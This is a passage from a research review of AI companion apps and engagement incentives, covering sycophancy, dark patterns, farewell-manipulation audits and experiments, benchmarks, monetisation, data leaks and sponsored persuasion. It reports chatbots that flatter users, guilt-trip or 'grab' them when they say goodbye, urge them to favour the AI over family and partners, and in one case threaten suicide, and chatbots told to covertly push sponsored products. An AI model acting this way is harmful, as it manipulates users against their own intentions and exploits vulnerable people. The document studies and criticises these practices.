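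OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when A/B results are good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but less with a user who remains satisfied while drifting away from friends, because long-term satisfaction is only one possible standard of benefit.

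### What providers say they optimise for

OpenAI has since denied that it tries to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also says that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That month, OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. When it announced ads in January 2026, it made the denial more strongly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

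Even if this is entirely true, the incentive that matters most for long relationships remains. Someone who checks in with a chatbot for five minutes every night and someone who cannot get through a day without it both count as daily users. Return visits were also part of the case for the GPT-4o update.

Anthropic decided against putting ads in its assistant, Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company when users stay longer and return more often, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company depends on the income. Anthropic earns money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it has less reason to prolong conversations. It still gains when subscribers renew, and it has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with a rival that sells ads.

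General statements like this are hard for outsiders to check. The company could more usefully disclose which measurements it uses to approve or block a new version, and whether it has ever rejected one that increased return visits.

### When the market punishes extraction

Many economists would expect extraction to correct itself. Users who get nothing from a product leave, warn others and try a competitor, so a company that wants subscribers for years should want them to benefit. OpenAI makes this argument about its own subscriptions. There is also evidence for it. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users over time, and they found that manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it. Competition can also delay a new source of revenue. In December 2025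 OpenAI postponed its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT (Nolan, 2025).

This discipline depends on users noticing the problem and connecting it with the product. Absurd praise is easy to notice and share as a screenshot, but a friendship fading over a year is not, and the user may blame the friend. Users must also be able to leave easily, which is not the case for someone who would lose a companion's personality and a year of shared history.

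High turnover can weaken a company's incentive to treat users well. If most people leave an app within weeks anyway, the company gives up little future income by taking what it can from them early. When only a small group of users is susceptible, their losses barely affect average ratings or total revenue. These users may also be the last to complain if they like the harmful replies.

Competition can also favour extraction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and handled signs of mental distress better. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

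## Tactics that prolong conversations and discourage leaving

A provider that wants people to come back can make its chatbot more useful or make leaving harder. Researchers have studied obstacles to leaving mostly at the moment when a user says goodbye. They have found that companion apps often try to stop the user from leaving, and that this keeps people talking a little longer, though not because they are enjoying themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how these tactics affect someone who has used the same app for months.

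### A list of 37 dark patterns

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describe 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots. They began with lists that other researchers had compiled for websites, games, social media and other technologies, and kept the patterns that could apply to a chatbot. They then worked out what form each one might take, looked for examples in current products, and sorted the patterns into five groups:

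- Data and memory exploitation, such as saving every conversation by default.
- Informationally misleading design, such as marketing an app as a companion that "truly cares".
- User autonomy compromised for engagement, such as rewards for logging in every day.
- False social and emotional connection, such as making users feel guilty for leaving.
- Incentivized and coercive monetization, such as making the free version deliberately worse.

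Some engagement tactics are conversational versions of social media's endless feed. ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and ChatGPT has also used teasers, offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. Replika users who log in several days in a row earn rewards they can spend on clothes or furniture for their companion. Other tactics are emotional. For example, a companion may claim to have watched a film and discuss what it liked. The companion app Kindroid has created social media accounts for its characters, where paying users can post on a companion's behalf.

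A protective feature can contain a dark pattern. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the button to continue is large and black. The option to stop is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it ends the conversation.

The list describes possible patterns and does not measure how often they occur. Many of the examples come from single test conversations, and Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies use some of the patterns, such as showing ads to users when they are emotionally vulnerable. Many patterns are also harmless or useful in some contexts. For example, the list classes a chatbot's request for room measurements after a question about furniture as data extraction, but someone furnishing a room may well want to be asked. Counting the patterns in an app is therefore little help in judging whether they harm its users. A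 chatbot's response to a goodbye is a clearer test, because the user has just said they want to leave.

### How often people say goodbye

Before testing how apps respond to a goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". They found one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. They also found one in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and about 12% of 2,198 conversations from their earlier research on loneliness.

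Farewells were more common in longer conversations, appearing in over half of the longest ones. Some of this increase may be an artefact, since a word search has more chances to find a match in a long conversation. Still, the people who talk the most seem more likely to say goodbye. A chatbot can use a farewell tactic only when the user says goodbye, which happens in a minority of departures.

### What companion apps reply

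For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges of casual talk, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies.

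The abstract of the 2025 working paper gives the share of manipulative replies as 43%, but its results section gives 37.4%. The lower figure matches the published counts, which show 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 when Flourish is excluded. The paper does not explain the 43% figure, which matches the average for the four apps left when Chai is also excluded (347 out of 800). The abstract may therefore reflect an earlier analysis that did not include Chai. Later accounts use the lower figure. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports "more than 37 percent", and a 2026 summary by De Freitas gives "over one-third".

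The researchers included Flourish as a contrast and expected it to behave differently. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it had no ads or premium add-ons at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave. But one app is not enough to show that the business model explains the difference, and the other five do not follow a simple pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest. Chai's low rate is also surprising because its developers had trained reward models to lengthen conversations.

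### What a manipulative goodbye does to the user

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults after exclusions (3,300 according to the abstract). In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then used a pop-up to tell participants that their required time was over and to have them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

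In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of the audit and both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
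| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user or forbids leaving | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

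News reports often repeat that these tactics increase activity after a goodbye by "up to 14 times". The figure comes from the hint, in which Jessie mentioned having "one more thing" to say before the user left. People who received it sent 3.4 more messages than those who received a neutral farewell, and 3.4 is more than 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23. The multiple is so large because at least three-quarters of the neutral group sent nothing more. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds, while the other four tactics each added about one message and 26 to 47 seconds.

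To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, then tested which feelings explained the extra activity. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the hint, but accounted for only six or seven extra seconds when the researchers repeated the test with new participants. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits people writing a quick objection and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These results are less certain than the differences in the table because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could only ask about feelings afterwards.

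The conversations support this account. The researchers read 250 in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply, and in 75% the participant repeated that they were leaving. Everyone who had received the hint showed curiosity. A third of those whom Jessie had "grabbed" reacted badly, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. Many participants were polite, including one in the "grabbed" group who offered to come back after eight that evening.

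So the company gained attention that the user's enjoyment does not explain. This does not show that the user was worse off. Cliffhangers in novels also keep people reading without necessarily harming them, and the researchers did not ask people who stayed for the "one more thing" whether they were glad they had.

People who read a reply that claimed to need the user, or that forbade leaving, were much more inclined to quit. The hint kept people longest without increasing their intent to quit, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The market may therefore not punish the tactic that prolongs conversations most. Noticing manipulation may offer some protection, since De Freitas's 2026 summary reports that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

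The apps suggested that the user was leaving too soon about twice as often as they hinted at something to come, even though hinting was the most effective tactic. A company that had tuned its chatbot's goodbyes for engagement would probably have done the reverse. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, but the replies may come from models imitating clingy characters in fiction and role-play. If so, further training on engagement could make the problem worse by steering chatbots towards hinting.

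All of this evidence comes from short encounters. The audit used artificial users on new accounts or in fresh conversations, so it shows only how the apps treat new users. In the experiments, paid participants chatted with a bot for fifteen minutes, then said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. The hint evidently works without a bond, but over a year-long relationship its effect could fade with repetition or grow with attachment.

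If the hint kept Ines on the app for an extra 82 seconds every night, it would add a little over eight hours a year to the 240 she already spends there. Farewell tactics alone are therefore unlikely to turn a good exchange into extraction. They are more useful as evidence of how a product behaves when the provider's interest conflicts with what the user has just asked for.

### Companions that resist a break-up

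The evidence on leaving an AI relationship for good, rather than ending a single conversation, comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, at roughly 18 to 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Some had used companion apps, while others had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Thirteen shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read what the chatbots had written.

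Many of the companions expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion repeatedly asked her every morning whether she really loved him. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Participants said they felt obliged to give comfort and reassurance. One also used up her daily free messages making up after arguments.

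Other replies encouraged users to put the relationship with their companion ahead of the people around them. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and that it would always be on her side. Another woman, while visiting her boyfriend, received notifications asking why she was with him instead. One companion, however, told a user that she should go out and talk to people, though it added that until then she would always have it.

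In the most extreme case, a 21-year-old woman wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it said it would kill itself if she did. She ended the relationship but told the researchers she was now afraid to try another. A second woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her.

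Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to retain users. Their evidence is good on what the chatbots wrote and how it felt to receive it, but it cannot establish what any company intended or how common such replies are. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and nearly all chose which excerpts to share. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The threat may have come from that description rather than from any attempt to increase engagement. Even so, the provider decides whether a character on its platform may threaten someone who wants to leave.

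### Benchmarks of companionship and manipulation

Benchmarks test many models with the same messages, which allows comparisons that interviews cannot provide. Most measure how a model handles intimacy and dependence in general, and cover goodbyes little or not at all.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark of 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that people show towards AI companions. The researchers classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). The researchers hold that users need both emotional support and appropriate boundaries, so the share of reinforcing replies is not a simple failure rate. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people confide in chatbots, has since reused the benchmark's scoring categories with three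 AI judges instead of one. One of those categories covers retention and engagement.

INTIMA scores single replies, while *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) follows whole conversations. A language model played four users in conversations of up to 12 turns, each starting with something ordinary, such as homework or a short story. In some conversations the user gradually came to treat the model as a person, bond with it or depend on it. In others the user did all three, and in a control group the user did none of them. When the user did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more than in the control group, according to the main AI judge. Models from the same company behaved much alike, which suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size.

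In the same research, two AI judges largely agreed on which conversations were worse (correlation 0.80), but they reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those 10, they disagreed about whether the behaviour had gone up or down. They still ranked the models in the same order. Benchmarks of this kind are therefore better at showing which model is worse than how bad either one is.

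The most recent scores come from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*. They took 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, or adapted them from such conversations, and checked models' replies against nine rules. One rule bans "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for. Others cover flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships. The results, updated with models released in September 2026, show fast but uneven progress:

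| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | about 60% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate, breaking at least one rule on 32.2% of messages, followed by GPT-6-Astra at 40.7%. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether a model discloses that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a person. Violation rates were higher in 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, but the models compared in much the same way.

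Huang and colleagues selected messages on which older models had already broken the rules, so these percentages do not estimate how often models break them in everyday use. The overall score also combines engagement hooks with eight other rules, so a model could score well and still make it hard for users to leave. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark specifically for dark patterns, uses synthetic prompts. Huang and colleagues criticise this practice because such prompts may not resemble what real users write.

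A larger problem is that benchmarks test a model rather than the product people use. Grok-4.7 has the best score in the table, but its maker, xAI, is one of two companies that Joshi and colleagues name for giving companion characters glamorised, hypersexualised looks by default. A persona, memory of past conversations and scheduled notifications can all change how the same model behaves when someone tries to leave.

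### How to run an exit test

An exit test measures how a finished product responds when a user tries to leave. The farewell audit was a simple version. An auditor could adapt it to long relationships as follows:

1. Choose the exits to test. Ending a session, cutting down, breaking up with a character and deleting an account are different requests, and an app may accept one and resist another.
2. Set up accounts in the app that customers use, with its default character and some popular user-made ones. Some accounts should be new, and others should hold several weeks of stored conversation.
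3. Have a language model play several kinds of user. In a control group, the simulated user makes an ordinary remark in place of the goodbye. If follow-up questions are just as common there, the app asks them all the time and is not reacting to the goodbye.
4. Say goodbye and record the reply. If the chatbot resists, repeat the goodbye and count how many it takes. Then stay away for a week and save every notification.
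5. Have two people classify the replies without knowing which app produced them. An AI judge can help with the volume once its answers match theirs. A reply passes if it accepts the goodbye without a new question, an offer or a claim of need.
6. Report the rate for each exit and each tactic, with a margin of error, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

These samples are small, so the measured rates are uncertain. Replika's rate of 31% in 200 replies is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 37%. Flourish's zero out of 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.5%, which would affect many people on an app with millions of users.

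The pass rule needs an exception for safety. If a user has hinted at suicide and then says goodbye, the chatbot should ask whether they are safe, even though this delays them.

Role-play is harder to judge. Someone who asked for a jealous boyfriend has little reason to object when he sulks at a goodbye, and the rules that Huang and colleagues use let an informed adult override the defaults by requesting role-play. But a user who enjoyed the jealousy at first may want to leave months later, while the character is still set up to be jealous. A workable standard would let the character sulk at an ordinary goodbye but require the app to drop the role once the user says plainly that they want to stop.

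## How companion apps obtain money and personal data

A provider benefits from keeping a user in the app only if the user pays, sees ads or supplies useful data. Companion apps make all three part of the relationship, so a user may buy a character a coat or answer its questions without thinking of either as a transaction. Most users spend little or nothing, but a few have spent thousands of dollars.

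### An audit of five popular apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded what a new customer encounters in a companion app. From a list of more than 130 apps, they kept those that simulate relationships and let users customise the character, then chose the five with the most users. In November 2025 a researcher followed the same script in each app, creating an account and a character, trying every free feature, then buying some in-app currency and a subscription and going through the steps to cancel. At least two researchers independently annotated each app and then compared their annotations.

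They counted dark patterns whether or not the designer had intended them, and found 276:

| App | Hidden or misleading information | Skewed choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

About half of the skewed choices were lopsided designs, typically a large "subscribe" button beside a small X. All five apps let users start using a feature before revealing that it cost money. Paradot, for example, announced that the character was forming memories, then showed a subscription offer when the user tried to read them. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time users opened a chat.

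The totals cannot be used to rank the apps by harm, because a small close button counts as much as a false claim about a paid feature, and an app with more screens has more places to find something. The annotators also disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often over whether something was ordinary selling or manipulation. Google Play reviews contain similar complaints, including one from a Nomi user who could not use the subscription features they had paid for. But the researchers searched for such complaints, so the reviews do not show how common the problem is.

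### How apps tie spending to affection

All five apps sell an in-app currency, which makes real prices harder to see and leaves users with small balances that they can use only by coming back. Replika, Linky and Paradot also give some away for the first visit each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so users see the offers whenever they collect it. Linky and Paradot also give currency to users who turn on notifications.

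The three apps with daily rewards also give the relationship a level. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Users therefore advance the relationship partly by doing what the company wants.

In Replika, the character's avatar stands behind the subscription offer and reacts happily when the user buys it something. Annotators could not agree whether a character thanking the user for a purchase is a dark pattern. People also thank each other for presents, but the character is software run by the company that keeps the money.

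Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. It was often unclear whether a message came from another user or an AI character. The app also has slot-machine games and "gacha" games, in which users spend currency to draw random cards of varying rarity.

The audit briefly followed new accounts whose user was registered as male and wanted to talk to female characters. It shows what the apps offer, but not how many people buy something as a result.

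Some developers are open about their intentions. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four people who had built companion or role-play apps. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone, said that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". His users can design a character for free but must pay when they click "create". Those who stay away for several days receive an automatic email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

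These tactics earned Campo little money. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month. A companion app can evidently sell upgrades without cutting off the conversation. Another developer, Dennis Colley, gives users of his app HereHaven unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies and extra personas.

### How much users spend, and how unevenly

By July 2025, people worldwide had spent $221 million in companion apps through the Apple and Google stores, according to estimates by the research firm Appfigures in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). This is about one dollar per download. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports that the apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025 and that revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025.

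These figures leave out websites and advertising. Broader estimates can be far larger. The Bureau cites one from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that puts the UK companion sector's revenue at £1.3 billion in 2024 alone, so the two estimates must cover different markets.

The top 10% of apps take 89% of revenue, and only 33 apps had passed $1 million in lifetime spending. These figures show little about how much individual users spend, because an app earns the same $5 million from a million people who spend $5 each as from a thousand who spend $5,000.

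The most detailed public accounts come from MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, which published them while preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, averaged 20 million monthly users, and 1.39 million people paid at least once. Paying users spent an average of about $5 over those nine months, down from $7 a year earlier. Advertising produced $11.2 million of the $18.8 million in revenue, or 60%. Most Talkie users therefore give the company attention and data but no money. More recent figures are not available because MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) combines Talkie with other products.

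Even if the average is $5, a few people could be spending ruinous amounts. No provider seems to have published how spending is distributed across its users, and the best evidence comes from a data leak. In 2025 the research group Cybernews found an unprotected server used by two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. According to the security news site teiss, the purchase records showed that some customers had paid up to $18,000 for in-app currency, and the two apps had probably earned more than $1 million in total. Daily Security Review's *AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances* reports that most users made small purchases and a small proportion made very large ones.

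Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reports that the leak exposed data on more than 400,000 people. If revenue was close to $1 million, the average user spent about $2.50 and the largest spenders spent about 7,000 times as much. The published accounts do not give the share of revenue that came from the top 1%, which would be more informative than the maximum. They also do not show whether the people who spent $18,000 could afford it or were glad they had spent it.

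Time spent on companion apps is probably less concentrated among a few users than money is, since nobody can use an app for more than 24 hours a day but in-app purchases may have no limit. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours. By those figures, the top 1% accounted for 6–8% of all time on the platform.

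### What happens to intimate data

Replika starts collecting personal data early by giving new users a long questionnaire about what they want and about their mental health. It also shows them a "diary" in the character's name, and Rauh and colleagues found that some entries encouraged users to reveal more. Photos also provide personal data. Seewa AI's software tagged about a third of uploaded images as "intimate".

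All five audited apps had default settings that could lead users to spend more time or money, or to give up privacy. These included public profiles, notifications turned on, and a paid chat model selected when free ones were available. Linky also suggested that the user turn off their VPN, a tool that hides their internet address.

Staff may then read the conversations. Seewa AI told users that their chats were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them and did read some. Luong also read many chats on OpenCharacter and found them disturbing. Reading chats can also protect users. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife, who run a role-play app from Romania, personally review content flagged as possibly harmful. Any system that looks for harm in conversations has to process the same intimate material, so better detection can mean less privacy.

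What companies may do with the data is often unclear. Linky's and Nomi's policies allowed its use for "any purpose", which Rauh and colleagues consider incompatible with European data protection law. HiWaifu's terms left it unclear whether the company shares messages with third parties, and Paradot's did not make clear how far users can control tracking. The researchers also found the policies ambiguous about whether conversations may be used to train AI models. Users may therefore be unable to find out whether their conversations will help to improve the next version, target ads, or both. Campo's email about an annoying boss is a more direct use of what a user confides, because it gives the user a reason to come back.

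Users also cannot be sure that their data will be deleted. Linky and Nomi did not give users the information European law requires about their data rights, which include the right to have their data erased. Even a company that honours every deletion request cannot easily remove what a model has learned from a conversation, and it cannot recall a leaked copy.

Leaks are a realistic risk. The server for Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos. *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security firm Oversecured examined 17 companion apps and found that attackers could reach stored conversations in 10 of them. In an earlier Mozilla Foundation review, 90% of romantic chatbots failed to meet minimum security standards. The audit and the review looked for vulnerabilities rather than actual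 breaches, so they do not show how likely a particular user's chats are to leak. But their results suggest that the cost of data exposure in the net benefit formula should rarely be zero.

### Advertising in general-purpose assistants

Advertising has spread from companion apps to general-purpose products. In May 2025, Google began showing ads to desktop users in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and by December it had extended the ads to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks.

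People may trust a recommendation more if it sounds like a friend's advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping answers, found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. These preferences are not ads, but a paid recommendation phrased the same way would be hard to recognise.

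Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice when books are being promoted to them in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book with either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The score below is the average across participants.

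| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

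Placing sponsored books first made little difference to how many people chose one, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Labels disclosing the sponsorship reduced that share by less than six percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Disclosure is therefore weak protection when the chatbot does the selling.

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Those the chatbot persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so some regretted the choice but most did not. However, the stakes were low because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Real sponsors may pay to promote something more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier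 experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild instructions to favour it.

Users who suspect steering can defend themselves by asking the chatbot for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, this short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But in the book experiment, only 22% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias, and the others would have had no reason to ask for a table.

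The results apply to chatbots instructed to promote products. An ad displayed separately from the answer is more like the neutral placement, which had little effect. The tests were also all short, and no experiment seems to have measured how people respond to a sponsored recommendation from a companion they have confided in for months.

### Telling exploitative spending from ordinary spending

People spend freely on concerts, pets and games, and the amount alone doesn't make a purchase exploitative. Four signs are more useful, though each can have an innocent explanation:

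| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An emotional appeal prompts the purchase | Withhold such appeals from a random group and compare spending | The user enjoys giving presents as part of the story |
| Spending exceeds the user's own limit | Compare it with a monthly budget set in advance | The budget was unrealistic, or the user planned a treat |
| Spending escalates | Track it over several months alongside satisfaction | The price rose, or the user wanted a new feature |
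| The user regrets it | Ask a week later, and count refund requests | The feature was faulty |

Suppose Ines gives herself a limit of $30 a month. Her subscription costs $20. One evening her companion says it is cold, and she buys it a $15 coat. Going $5 over her limit once means very little. But if by summer she is spending $60 a month, mostly after similar remarks, and regularly regrets it, all four signs are present.

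Refund requests are the weakest of these measures because they depend on the company's rules. MiniMax, for instance, charges for subscriptions upfront and does not refund them, so a dissatisfied customer has little reason to ask. Regret is also easy to miss when users do not know what influenced them. The book experiment suggests it is better to ask users whether they would still make a purchase now that they know how the app prompted it.

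Even when a user says directly that a companion app is worth the money, it can remain unclear whether the relationship is one-sided. A 20-year-old man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion, which claimed to be autistic like him, helped his mental health and that "the $40 is worth it". He also said he had decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but failed because its characters seemed so lifelike. The first statement is evidence that he benefits, while the second suggests that some of his use goes against his own intentions, and both could be true.

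### What gambling regulators monitor

Britain's Gambling Commission already requires online operators to look for customers who may be harming themselves by gambling. Operators must monitor how much customers spend and in what pattern, how long they play, how they gamble, what they tell customer service, and whether they use tools such as deposit limits. An operator that sees signs of harm must act, for example by contacting the customer or restricting the account.

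Researchers have tested markers of this kind by comparing account records with players' answers to questionnaires about gambling problems, or with their later requests to be barred. The records identify people at risk better than chance, but they also flag some players who report no problem and miss others who do, partly because an operator sees only its own accounts and a customer may gamble on several sites. Requests to be barred are also an imperfect measure of gambling problems, since some people ask as a precaution and many with serious problems never ask.

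Several gambling markers would transfer well to companion apps. A provider could look for users who repeatedly raise their own spending limit, make several purchases in one night, or cancel and resubscribe within days. Linky's slot machines and card draws are so close to gambling that the original markers might work almost unchanged.

The comparison with gambling is weaker in other respects. Gamblers often try to win back their losses, which is one of the clearest warning signs of a gambling problem, but companion app subscribers have no way to win money back. More time on a slot machine also usually means a larger expected loss, whereas more conversation with a companion may benefit an isolated user.

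Spending is also a poor measure of dependence when an app charges a flat fee or makes money from ads. Someone who talks to a companion for six hours a day can pay the same $20 a month as someone who uses it twice a week, and a Talkie user who never pays can still watch its ads every evening. Markers based on spending would miss both heavy users. Nobody seems to have tested whether any gambling marker predicts harm among people who use companion apps.

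## Experiments that follow users for weeks

Records of spending and use show what a provider gains from a relationship, but not whether the user is better off. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or another activity, and followed them for one to six weeks. People usually felt better right after a conversation, but by the end of the trials most measures of loneliness and mental health had barely changed.

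### Setting a chatbot's warmth to five strengths

The largest trials come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. To study how relationship-seeking behaviour affects people over time, Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose warmth they could adjust while changing as little else as possible.

They did this with a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, to train a vector (another list of numbers) that changes how relationship-seeking the model's replies are. Adding the vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot by multiplying the vector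 by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, with 0 leaving the model as Meta had released it.

Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more flattering. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. The trials therefore measured the effects of warmth and flattery together.

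In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance also decided whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. The main trial used three sets of measures:

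- After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100.
- Every Friday they answered questions about attachment. One of these measured separation distress, through agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".
- Before and after the month they filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

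### How liking and attachment changed over four weeks

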